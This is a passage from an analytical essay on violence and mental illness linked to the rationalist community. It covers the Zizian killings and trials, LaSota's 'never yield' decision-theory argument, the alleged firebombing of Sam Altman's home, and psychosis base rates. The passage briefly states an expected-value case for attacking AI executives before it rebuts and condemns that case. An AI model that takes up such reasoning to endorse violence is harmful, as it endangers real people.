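- Felix (Ophelia) Bauckholt, a member of the group, whom a border agent shot.

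News reports often group the six deaths together. VTDigger refers to a "string of six homicides" linked to the Zizians. Four of the dead were outsiders, and prosecutors accuse members of the group of killing them. The other two were members who were killed by people whom members had allegedly attacked. Prosecutors charged Leatham and another tenant, Suri Dao, with the murder of Borhanian, one of the two members, on the theory that the attack made them responsible for the shot Lind fired.

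### The court cases

A few weeks after the Vermont shootout, police in western Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, who had parked two box trucks on a stranger's land. After these arrests, seven people were in jail in three states, and their cases have moved slowly.

| Accused | Main charges | Response | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Attempted murder of Lind and murder of Borhanian (California) | Both are contesting the charges, and Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty | Trial postponed several times; Dao's case suspended for competency hearings (February 2026) |
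| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind (California) | Pleaded not guilty | Awaiting trial (February 2026); could face the death penalty |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland (federal court, Vermont) | Pleaded not guilty | Judge set a hearing for November 23, 2026; could face the death penalty |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents (Pennsylvania); lying to a gun dealer (federal court, Vermont) | Denies killing her parents | Charged with murder in June 2026; no court appearance yet on the gun charge |
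| Jack LaSota | Possessing a gun as a fugitive (federal court, Maryland) | Pleaded not guilty | Will represent herself (November 2026) |
| LaSota, Zajko and Blank | Trespassing, guns and LSD (state court, Maryland) | All pleaded not guilty | Trial scheduled for October 2026 after earlier delays |

In California, Lind's death left prosecutors short of evidence about the 2022 attack. Courthouse News reported that their main backup witness is about 80 and losing his memory. Snyder entered his plea in March 2025, according to Hopkins. Leatham had earlier insisted on a vegan lawyer, and that September asked for a new one. Dao returned to the county jail from a state prison the same month (SFist, *Two Zizian defendants back in Solano County court one seeking new attorney*, 2025).

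More is public about the case against Michelle Zajko than about the others, because the police set out their evidence in an affidavit. A neighbor's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving at her parents' house at about 11:29 p.m. and, two minutes later, a voice that seemed to shout "Mom". Investigators say the gun that killed her parents had also fired casings found behind her home in Vermont, where she used to practice shooting. They also found a list of mistakes on her phone, including leaving shell casings behind. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A former Delco woman tied to the Zizians extremist group* adds that investigators believe LaSota and Blank made the trip with her, and that all three left their phones in Vermont so nobody could trace them. No prosecutor has charged LaSota or Blank with the killings.

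The district attorney concedes he has no "smoking gun". Zajko wrote to reporters from jail that she did not murder her parents, and in court filings she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. Troopers found two casings near the bodies but no gun, so if that is what happened, someone must have taken the gun away. Zajko's aunt says that at the funeral Zajko said she knew who the killer was but would not name them.

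Youngblut's lawyers dispute the official account of the shootout. In one filing, they wrote that there were reasons to doubt the "accuracy and forthrightness" of what officers had said (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). By then they had waited 18 months for the government's evidence and received little of it, and they feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones (Vermont Business Magazine, 2026, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*). The judge was also unhappy with the pace, and in September 2026, at the first hearing in over a year, she said she would no longer leave the exchange of evidence unsupervised (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

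### The argument for never yielding

LaSota's blog is the main source for the group's ideas. It is hard to read, with a private vocabulary drawn from *Star Wars* and vampire stories, and nobody outside the group knows how much of it the others accepted. Brennan and other rationalists who have studied the group attribute roughly this argument to it:

1. People make threats when they expect the other person to give in.
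2. What they expect depends on what kind of person they think they are dealing with.
3. Under timeless decision theory, choosing now also settles what the same reasoning produces everywhere else, including in the mind of someone deciding whether to threaten you.
4. If you give in once, you are therefore a person worth threatening, and people will have threatened you more in the past as well as in the future.
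5. If you would rather die than give in, people will foresee this and leave you alone.
6. So you should resist every threat, whatever it costs, and always escalate.

The first two steps are common sense, and the third is a fair summary of the theory. The fifth is sometimes true. The sixth contains two conclusions, and the second, about escalating, doesn't follow from anything before it.

LaSota had a personal reason to care about this. She wrote that she had once feared a variation on Roko's basilisk, in which hostile AIs would band together to demoralize her through torture. She reasoned that she should ignore these threats, but doubted that she could control her emotions enough to do so. A firm enough commitment to never yielding would have protected her from such threats.

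Other ideas on the blog made the rule harder to relax. LaSota thought that people had made their deepest choices long ago and that their present actions mostly reveal those choices, so she saw even a small compromise as evidence of something terrible in the person who made it. She believed that ordinary social rules keep people from acting on their real values, and compared rejecting those rules to joining the Sith, the villains of *Star Wars*. Open Vallejo found that people connected with the group used the phrase "vegan Sith". LaSota also considered eating meat a grave crime, so in her view nearly every landlord, police officer or parent was guilty of one before any quarrel began.

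### Trying it with numbers

Suppose you lose 10 by giving in to a threat and 100 if the other side carries it out. Let q be the probability that the other side foresees your refusal and backs off. If you refuse, you lose 100 × (1 − q) on average, which is less than 10 only if q is more than 0.9. If the other side backs off 95% of the time, you lose an average of 5 by refusing, so refusing is the better choice. If it backs off half the time, you lose an average of 50, five times as much as by giving in.

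This is a little unfair to LaSota's side, because people who give in may receive more threats. Suppose a school bully demands 10 every week. A pupil who refuses takes one beating, as bad as losing 100, and then the bully moves on to an easier target. From the eleventh week onward, she is better off than if she had paid. Refusing is good advice in cases like this, and that advice is much older than timeless decision theory.

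In an eviction, by contrast, a landlord who is owed rent gets a court order, and sheriff's deputies enforce it. The deputies haven't read the tenants' blog, and reading it would lead them to bring more deputies, not to back down. With q close to zero, a tenant who refuses loses 100 and one who leaves loses 10. Waiting doesn't help, since the county will keep sending people until the tenants are gone.

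Police forces already follow a rule much like LaSota's. If officers backed down whenever a suspect fought back, more suspects would fight, so departments train officers to stand their ground and send reinforcements when one of them is in trouble. A reputation for never yielding can deter someone who is free to pick another target, but not an institution with the same commitment, and the weaker side loses heavily when the two clash.

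The argument also works only if the other side knows whom it is dealing with, because a policy can't deter people who don't know about it. Even if the occupants of the car Maland stopped on a highway had sincerely resolved never to submit to an arrest, he could hardly have foreseen what that resolution would mean for him.

Now suppose you escalate, and if the other side doesn't back off, you end up dead or in prison for life, at a cost of 1,000. Escalating beats giving in only if it makes the other side back off more than 99% of the time. It beats refusing quietly only if it frightens off far more people. If quiet refusal works half the time, and so costs 50 on average, escalation has to work more than 95% of the time to do better. Against deputies who never back off, leaving costs 10, sitting on the floor costs 100 and attacking someone costs 1,000.

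All these losses fall on the person making the choice. The calculation leaves out Lind's lost eye and Maland's death. Decision theory takes an agent's goals as given, so it counts harm to other people only if the agent cares about them.

### What functional decision theory recommends

Under functional decision theory, which replaced the timeless version, agents should refuse some blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares use an example in which the blackmailer has a secret that would cost both her and the victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts it only if she is sure the victim will pay, so a victim who would refuse never receives the demand.

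This example has little in common with the situation in Vallejo. Lind could not read his tenants' minds, and evicting them would not have ruined him. Most importantly, he wanted them off his land whether or not the prospect of eviction changed their behavior, while the blackmailer has no wish to publish the secret and gains only if her victim pays. A landlord who enforces a court order to get his property back isn't making that kind of threat.

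The victim in the example also does nothing except keep her money, and the theory gives her no reason to attack the blackmailer. Under the theory, an agent compares whole policies by their results, given how other people really respond, and chooses the best one. With the numbers above, the best policy toward deputies is to pack. For someone who demands $6 of a $10 pot, Yudkowsky proposed refusing just often enough to make the greedy demand unprofitable. Resisting more than that only increases one's own losses.

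The policy's record is bad. Within little more than five years of the 2019 protest, two of the group's members had died of gunshot wounds, one during the attack on Lind and the other in the Vermont shootout, and seven people associated with the group were in jail. A defender might reply that a policy can work on the whole despite rare disasters, and that outsiders see only the disasters. This is legitimate reasoning in decision theory, since a person who walks away from every unfair offer will lose some good deals and may still come out ahead. But the defense depends on how often disasters happen, and any threats the policy prevented would have to outweigh these deaths and jailings.

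### How well the theory fits each death

Brennan thinks the beliefs were the core of what went wrong. The strongest evidence is that LaSota published them years before anybody died, so they weren't invented afterward to excuse a killing. Some of what the group is accused of also looks like those beliefs put into practice.

The 2022 attack fits best. The tenants faced a deadline, their landlord had the law on his side, and they allegedly attacked him with a sword. The Vermont shootout may fit too. If the prosecutors are right, Youngblut opened fire immediately during a traffic stop, when she could have waited to see what the agents wanted.

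The rule explains Lind's death less well. According to the complaint, Snyder killed him to stop him from testifying, and criminals with no interest in philosophy kill witnesses for the same reason. The deaths of the Zajkos hardly fit the rule. In her last messages to her father, Michelle Zajko complained that her mother insulted her way of life, but her mother had already backed off, sending a birthday message with an apology nine hours before the shooting. The Philadelphia Inquirer's unnamed sources mention an estate worth several million dollars, while the prosecutor says the motive is hard to determine.

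If the group had a rule of always escalating, its members also seem to have broken it several times. If LaSota did fake her death, she ran away from a threat. When Pennsylvania police briefly detained Zajko and Blank at a hotel in January 2023, LaSota refused to answer questions. When troopers found the three in Maryland two years later, they had several guns and wore ammunition on their belts. The trooper in charge testified that LaSota told him they were willing to leave, though none of them would say who they were. Prosecutors charged Zajko with resisting arrest, but nobody fired.

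### Isolation, illness, poverty and fear

After 2019 the group had little contact with people who might have argued with it. The members lived in trucks and rented houses, mostly with one another, and the rationalists who best understood their vocabulary were by then their enemies. Isolation could make a bad theory seem obvious, but it is less likely to lead to an attack by itself, since many people live in remote places with a few close friends without attacking anyone.

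Loss of sleep may have contributed. LaSota taught that the two halves of the brain are separate people, each with its own gender and moral character, and she and a friend tried to let one half sleep while the other stayed awake. Humans can't do this the way dolphins can, so the exercise keeps people from sleeping properly, and going without sleep for long can cause suspicion or hallucinations in a healthy person. A reader who had worked through these ideas with LaSota online died by suicide in 2018, a death that isn't among the six. But no public evidence shows that anyone was still doing the exercises in 2022 or 2025.

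The courts have taken up the question of mental illness. In March 2026, LaSota's lawyer told a federal judge that LaSota might be unable to understand the proceedings. CP24's *Leader of cultlike group linked to 6 deaths to be assessed* (2026) reports that LaSota had equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organized crime ring. The judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation, according to The Banner. LaSota said that the lawyer had a conflict of interest and that she wanted to represent herself. By November she had won the right to do so, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026). A judge can allow this only if the defendant is competent to stand trial.

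Competency concerns only whether a defendant can follow the case and help with the defense now. It doesn't settle what her state of mind was years earlier, and a year in jail could worsen anyone's mental state. Odd behavior in court is also ambiguous, since a person who refuses to stand for a judge may be ill or may have decided on principle never to cooperate.

Poverty is a small part of the explanation. The tenants owed rent and were about to lose their home, which would frighten anyone. But several people in or near the group had excellent prospects. Borhanian had been an engineer at Google, and Bauckholt had worked as a trader. Those who were poor were in that position partly because of how they had chosen to live.

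Fear of persecution is the most serious rival explanation. Several people in the group are transgender, and they have repeatedly spoken of being persecuted. The Banner reported that LaSota called the federal case against her part of a "genocide" against transgender people. Leatham accused a court in April 2025 of withholding her hormones as a form of conversion therapy. "If I am killed in police custody, it was murder!" she shouted, according to The Independent. Zajko compared the coverage of her friends to witch hunts.

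These claims go far beyond the evidence, but the fear has some basis. Jails are dangerous for transgender women, and some of the press has been openly hostile. The Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial* (2026), for instance, introduces the group as a "transgender death-obsessed cult". But almost no transgender people who fear the police attack anyone, so fear can't be the whole explanation either.

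Fear could still explain much of a refusal to yield. The earlier example assumed a loss of 10 for giving in and 100 for a carried-out threat. Someone who believes that an arrest will end in torture or death may put the loss from giving in at 100 too. Refusing is then no worse than yielding even if the other side never backs off, and better if there is any chance that it will. A terrified person can reach this conclusion with the most ordinary theory of choice, or with no theory, and from outside she would look exactly like a person applying LaSota's rule.

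The beliefs and the fear probably reinforced each other. Believing that every concession invites more abuse makes a police officer's order more alarming, and expecting abuse makes a theory that forbids concessions more attractive. Brennan may be right that the beliefs came first for LaSota, who was writing about blackmail before the 2019 arrests. Leatham's case suggests the opposite order, since her life seems to have deteriorated after the police took her to jail. Hardly anything is public about how Snyder and Youngblut, who were teenagers when the protest took place, came to the ideas.

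### What the trials could add

Former members could say whether, on the night before the attack on Lind, the group talked about timeless decision theory or about where they were going to sleep, but Brennan found none to interview. The defendants have good reasons to keep quiet, and the three in Maryland have been preparing a joint defense. Blank is the most likely to break with the others. His parents have asked the judge to release him on bail, and his lawyer argues that he should not be in jail "because of the company in which he was arrested".

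Convictions alone might not show whether the group's ideas led to the violence. A jury in Pennsylvania can find that Zajko killed her parents without deciding why, and a jury in California can convict Leatham and Dao without hearing about the blog. Testimony from a defendant who took a plea deal would probably reveal more.

The sentencing stage of a capital trial might too. If a jury convicts Youngblut, it will then have to choose between death and life in prison, and her lawyers may present her whole history, including her friends, her health and her beliefs. That is a long way off. In September 2026 the two sides had not yet agreed on a timetable for pretrial motions, and the judge said she would set one if they couldn't.

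## Attacks by individuals who feared extinction from AI

In April 2026, prosecutors in San Francisco brought a case accusing Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a suburb of Houston, of trying to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over AI. They say he had written about humanity's "impending extinction". Prosecutors have not accused the Zizians of attacking anyone over AI.

### The firebombing of Altman's home

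*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), written by an FBI agent, gives the government's account. At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, Moreno-Gama allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either location, and police arrested him at the headquarters with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

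The document is the main evidence of motive. Its first part, "Your Last Warning", bore Moreno-Gama's name, said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part discussed the danger of AI to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived, and it described his survival as "a sign from the divine" that he should redeem himself. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

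The writer thought he had to act himself if he was going to urge others to kill. He wrote, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". In that sentence, he presents the attack as proof of his sincerity and doesn't address whether it would make extinction less likely.

The state charges include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. They carry penalties from 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) alleges that the defendant traveled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison,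 and possession of an unregistered "firearm", a term that in federal law covers firebombs. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the federal prosecutor said he would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

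Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, as Newsday (2026) reported. His public defender, Diamond Ward, had already called the case "a property crime at best", in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She pointed out that no one was injured, but attempted murder requires only an intent to kill, not an injury. If he wrote the document, it will be hard to argue that he lacked that intent.

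After a hearing on July 8, Ward also said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now getting treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). "Daniel needs care and not to be caged," she said, and accused the district attorney of oversimplifying the case. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a California judge pauses a prosecution for treatment and can later drop the charges, but his lawyers were not asking for it at that stage. The judge set the preliminary hearing, where prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, for August 19.

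He may also have had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that detectives wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may have known nothing about his plans.

### Gunfire two days later

Early on April 12, someone in a car apparently fired a gun near Altman's home. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) presents this as a second attack on the house, but says it was unclear whether anyone had deliberately aimed at it. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) refers only to "possible shots fired" and a car that drove past "a residence", and gives no motive.

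Police arrested a 25-year-old woman and a 23-year-old man for negligent discharge, which in California means firing a gun so carelessly that it could hurt someone. Police did not book the pair for shooting at an occupied house, which is a more serious crime. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman. No public evidence links it to fear of AI, so it shouldn't be counted as an anti-AI attack, though headlines that weekend made it look like the start of a campaign.

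### The threat to OpenAI's offices

No attack took place in the other relevant San Francisco case. On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told staff there to stay inside after it received information that a man connected with Stop AI wanted to hurt its employees. Stop AI is a small protest group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI because it expects such a system to kill everyone. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. *Wired* reported that hours earlier, the man had announced on social media that he was no longer part of the group.

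Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The member he assaulted feared that he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies. Stop AI said it had expelled him and warned the police and the companies.

He had joined the protests because he feared extinction from AI. It is much less certain whether he ever meant to hurt anyone at OpenAI, because the public evidence is what frightened colleagues said about him after a fight over money. Their warning was still reasonable, since they knew him and had just seen him become violent.

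An older case involved nanotechnology rather than AI. In August 2011, a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. According to *Nature*, the group that claimed responsibility said in its statement that it feared self-replicating nanomachines would turn all life on Earth into "grey goo". But extinction was only one of the group's several grievances. Its main inspiration was Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber, who objected to technology chiefly because he thought it destroyed human freedom.

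### The charge against people who predict doom

After the firebombing, Altman posted a photograph of his husband and toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

People who predict extinction have long been accused of supplying a motive for murder, even if they never suggest it. Someone who believes that a handful of named executives are about to kill everyone, including her children, can appear to have a case for self-defense. The expected-value arithmetic from earlier sections strengthens that apparent case. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, an attack that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average. The usual deterrents are also weaker, since a life sentence means little to someone who is certain that everyone will be dead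 in five years.

Critics often cite Yudkowsky's 2023 opinion essay in *Time*, in which he called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He was proposing that governments enforce a treaty as they enforce other laws, using force if necessary. This does not justify a private citizen throwing a firebomb, but a careless or disturbed reader might remember the airstrike and forget that it was meant to enforce a treaty.

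Talk of extinction alone can't justify the accusation, because AI companies talk about it too. In May 2023, Altman himself signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The accusation is stronger against people who also say doom is nearly certain and blame particular individuals.

Campaign groups condemned the firebombing at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate over AI. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt, told the Associated Press that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier. He had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though someone had flagged one as "ambiguous".

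### Three replies

People who want AI stopped tend to give three reasons against violence, the most practical being that it wouldn't work. If Altman died, OpenAI would appoint someone else, and its competitors in California and China would carry on. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI think that only an agreement between governments could stop the most dangerous development, and killing an executive does nothing to bring one about.

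Another reply is that violence discredits the cause. If an attack makes officials less willing to listen to warnings, and so raises the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, the expected loss is 10,000 lives by the same calculation that seemed to justify the attack. Enormous stakes magnify an action's effect whether it is good or bad, and the attacker has to guess which it will be.

The record of political violence suggests that the guess would usually be wrong. The political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) studied 28 groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organizations and judged that they had achieved 7% of their 42 policy goals. Most of the groups wanted territory or a change of government, so the figure may not apply to AI policy, but it is a poor record for organizations with far more people and money than a lone attacker.

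Both of these replies depend on predictions, so a person who thinks he is the exception can reject them. The last reply, that murder is wrong even if it would help, doesn't have this weakness. Most people need no theory to accept it, but a strict consequentialist does. Yudkowsky offered one in a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that human minds are prone to find noble reasons for doing terrible things. Someone who concludes that a killing would serve the greater good should therefore decide that their reasoning has probably gone wrong, and keep to the rule against killing.

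The practical replies might not have addressed Moreno-Gama's motives, since the alleged document's writer seems to have cared more about proving his sincerity than about results. Skeptics sometimes also treat violence as the test of sincere belief when they taunt people who predict extinction by asking why they haven't bombed anything if they really believe it. That test would wrongly count nearly everyone who has devoted a career to preventing extinction as insincere.

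### Mental illness among lone attackers

The standard study of mental illness in such cases, by Emily Corner and Paul Gill (2015), compared 119 terrorists who had acted alone with 119 who had belonged to groups. Of the lone attackers, 38 (about 32%) had a history of mental illness, compared with four (about 3%) of the group members. The odds of having such a history were about 13.5 times as high for the lone attackers.

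That ratio compares lone terrorists with terrorists in groups, not with the general public. More than a fifth of American adults have a mental illness in any given year, so the 3% among group members is the unusual figure. Groups may turn away recruits who seem unstable, since an unreliable member can get everyone arrested. Press reports, the source of much of the data, may also give more detail about the mental health of lone attackers than of minor group members.

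Corner, Gill and Mason (2016) found schizophrenia in 8.5% of 153 lone attackers, against roughly 1% of the general population. Still, more than nine in ten of the attackers did not have that diagnosis, and hardly anyone with schizophrenia ever commits an act of terrorism.

Lone attackers are also not always isolated. In the 2015 study, those with a mental illness were about 18 times more likely than the others to have a spouse or partner involved in a wider movement. That figure is based on too few people to be precise, but it is evidence against the idea that mentally ill attackers invent their causes by themselves. In an earlier study of the same 119 people, Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert (2014) found that 64% had told family or friends that they intended to act.

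### How an illness and an ideology can both contribute

Ward and the prosecutors seem to offer competing explanations, that he was a sick young man or a committed opponent of AI, but he could easily have been both. Psychosis can make a frightening idea feel certain, urgent and personally addressed to the sufferer, and it can drive away friends who might have argued against the idea. The content of delusions comes from the sufferer's surroundings, and at various times has included demons, radio waves and the CIA. An ideology can supply a real enemy whom the sufferer can locate.

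Planning doesn't rule out mental illness either, since people with delusions can still book hotels and buy kerosene. An FBI official said the attack was "planned, targeted and extremely serious", and that may be true even if the attacker was psychotic.

Psychiatrists have trouble telling psychosis from extreme belief even when they can examine the attacker at length. After Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, one pair of court-appointed psychiatrists diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, partly because of his grandiose talk about a secret order of knights and a coming civil war. A second pair found that he was not psychotic, and the court agreed with them. Many of the ideas that had sounded insane were commonplace on the far-right websites he read. Evaluating Moreno-Gama will pose a similar difficulty. Plenty of sane, well-informed people believe that AI may kill everyone,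 so the belief alone is not a symptom. The evaluator would have to look at how he came to hold it, and at things fellow believers don't share, such as expecting a sign from the divine.

It may not make sense to ask how much of an attack was due to belief in AI extinction and how much to mental illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would be committed by two in ten million people who have only the belief, five in ten million who have only a certain psychosis, and 50 in ten million who have both. Among people with both, removing the belief would prevent 45 of the 50 attacks, or 90%, and removing the psychosis would prevent 48, or 96%. These shares add up to more than 100% because most of the attacks need both causes. If Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors allege, his lawyer could be right that he would have hurt no one had he been well, and Altman could still be right to worry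 about the rhetoric.

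## Whether the beliefs cause the harm

The people involved had ideas in common that could explain these harms, but many of them also shared houses, drugs, money troubles or an anxious temperament. There are three other explanations to consider.

If the beliefs themselves cause the harm, then among otherwise similar people, those who hold them more strongly should suffer more, and those who give them up should improve. Someone who read about the ideas in a book, on their own, should also be at risk.

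Alternatively, the beliefs may attract people who were already ill or in trouble. If so, their problems should start before they hear of LessWrong and continue if they leave it for a church or a climate campaign.

On a third view, group conditions cause the harm and the beliefs serve only as justification. If so, isolated groups should become harmful about equally often whatever they believe, and a believer who lives with her family and works at a bank should be fine.

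One of Brennan's interviewees suspects instead that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, and that their dysfunction gets more attention because abuse and murder are more interesting when they come with a complicated philosophy. If so, a count of all cases, including the little-known ones, would show no higher rate among rationalists.

### How many cases of psychosis to expect

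The last explanation is easiest to check for psychosis, because researchers know roughly how common it is. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled results from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 adults a year. If the rationalist community had 5,000 members, a rate rounded to 25 per 100,000 would mean 12 or 13 new cases over ten years even if its ideas were harmless. Some of those people would talk about AI while ill because they already talked about it before.

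The estimate is very rough. The lowest rate in the pool, from Santiago, Spain, would give three cases, and the highest, from the United States, would give 45. Some of that gap exists because researchers who search a whole health system's records tend to find more cases than those who count people arriving at a clinic.

The expected number is higher for a group that is young and mostly male. In a six-country study that Jongsma and colleagues cite, the rate was 44.2 per 100,000 at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64, and men's overall risk was 1.44 times women's. Of the 558 people who answered a LessWrong survey in 2023, about half were under 30 and 89% gave their sex at birth as male. The sex ratio alone would raise the expected number from 13 to about 15. If all 5,000 members were aged 18 to 24 for the whole decade, it would be 22.

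Drug use could also raise the expected number of cases. *The incidence of non-affective psychotic disorders in Chile between 2005 and 2018* describes earlier research in which rates varied sevenfold between 17 places, partly in line with local cannabis use. If daily users have three times the usual risk, and make up 20% of the community but 5% of the general population, the expected number rises from 13 to about 17. The pooled rate of 26.6 also excludes psychosis that doctors attribute to drugs, so it would leave out a person who breaks down for a week after taking LSD, even though the community's own stories would include them.

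The size of the community is the biggest unknown. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 responses to a survey run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX), but many of the blog's readers have never met a rationalist. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, only 12% said that seeing other members in person was a constant part of their everyday life. A core of 1,000 people would have about three new cases in a decade, while 20,000 regular readers would have about 53.

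Nobody has a full count of cases to compare with these numbers. A dozen publicly known cases in ten years would not be unusual for a community of 5,000, but families may have kept others private.

Clusters of cases are harder to explain by chance. Alexander and Michael Vassar agreed that several related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community. At the pooled rate, a circle of 50 friends would average one new case every 75 years. If three of them became psychotic within two years, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, even in a community with a hundred such circles. Such a cluster still wouldn't show that the beliefs were responsible, because friends take the same drugs and stay up on the same nights, and fragile people may seek each other out.

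The same exercise is much weaker for killings because the result depends on which population is counted. There is no neutral way to choose one, especially as the Zizians had broken with the community years earlier. The American homicide rate is about six per 100,000 a year, so 5,000 people who killed at that rate would kill three people in a decade. Prosecutors accuse the Zizians of killing four outsiders, which is close to that figure, although well-educated programmers should kill far less often than the national average. For the dozen or so people in the group alone, the expected number over three years is about 0.002. The deaths are also linked, so they are closer to one event than to four, and no jury has yet decided who was responsible for any of them.

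### What readers report about their own health

Surveys of diagnoses give the selection explanation some support, but not for psychosis. *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* compared readers' answers with American base rates taken from Wikipedia. About 25% of respondents had been diagnosed with depression, against a base rate of 17%, and 8% with autism, against 1.5%. The figures for OCD were close, at 2.7% and 2.3%, though another 5.6% of respondents thought they had it but had no diagnosis. Only 0.8% reported a schizophrenia-spectrum disorder, slightly below the base rate of 1.1%.

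These comparisons are unreliable. Someone having a psychotic episode is unlikely to fill in a long questionnaire about blogs. Diagnoses also depend on who can afford a doctor and is willing to see one. For anxiety disorders, the rate among readers was half the national rate, probably because the national figure includes many undiagnosed cases.

The figures for effective altruists are higher and no easier to interpret. In the 2018 survey of 303 people mentioned earlier, 71% had a mental disorder or suspected that they did. The analyst concluded that some selection effect must be involved, but could not say whether effective altruism or the survey itself had attracted people with disorders.

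The movement's 2022 general survey avoids part of this problem because mental health was not its main subject. According to *Positive effects of EA on mental health*, most respondents said their involvement had improved their mental health or made no difference. A quick analysis also found no significant difference between people focused on the long-term future and those focused on nearer causes such as global poverty. If astronomical stakes commonly caused distress by themselves, the first group should have done worse.

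This is the best evidence that that belief doesn't cause everyday unhappiness. It can't rule out rarer harm, because a few badly hurt people would barely change an average, and some of the people who were badly hurt had probably left the movement before 2022. No one has compared effective altruists with outsiders of the same age, country and education.

### The cultic milieu

Brennan argues for selection by temperament more than by illness. The argument borrows from the sociologist Colin Campbell, who in 1972 coined the term "cultic milieu" for a society's unorthodox beliefs and the people, groups and media that spread them. In his entry "Cult" in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, he describes it as the point where "deviant science meets deviant religion". Spiritualists, faith healers and believers in lost civilizations don't agree on much, but they read each other's magazines,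 go to the same lectures and share an attitude called seekership. The sociologists who introduced that word in 1965 thought seekers were floundering. Campbell disagrees, because seekers tend to find some truth in every doctrine and feel each move brings them closer to enlightenment.

In 2022 Brennan pointed out that rationalists read economists and historians rather than experts on UFOs, so their community is mostly outside this milieu. But Brennan thought the community and the milieu attract the same kind of people, who distrust authority, want to work things out for themselves and enjoy knowing secrets. That would explain why some rationalists come to believe in chakras, traditional Catholicism or demons despite so much practice at reasoning.

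The seekership explanation is plausible, but it rests on impressions, and dramatic cases, such as a friend who starts summoning demons, are easier to remember. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, two-thirds of respondents were atheists who did not consider themselves spiritual, and fewer than 4% were committed theists. Seekership is also better at explaining why people arrive than why they get hurt. Campbell's seekers drift through small, short-lived groups, but some people stayed at Leverage for years.

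Brennan's later article suggests a more direct selection effect among the people who got hurt. Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise that anyone who learns to think well can solve all their problems and help shape the future, which appeals most to people with serious problems. Most members of the troubled groups were in precarious positions, for example mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for somewhere to sleep. Transgender people whose families had rejected them were especially likely to join.

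A vulnerable person who holds these beliefs won't necessarily be harmed. Mike Blume was vulnerable and held them when he moved into Benton House, but he got better there, which supports the view that group conditions matter most.

Maximilian Snyder's case may be evidence that the beliefs themselves can cause harm. He has pleaded not guilty to murdering Curtis Lind. According to Brennan, he seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog. If so, she could not have controlled his sleep or his friendships. But he had applied to marry Teresa Youngblut, another of the accused, so he was not simply a solitary reader.

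### When a strange belief is a symptom

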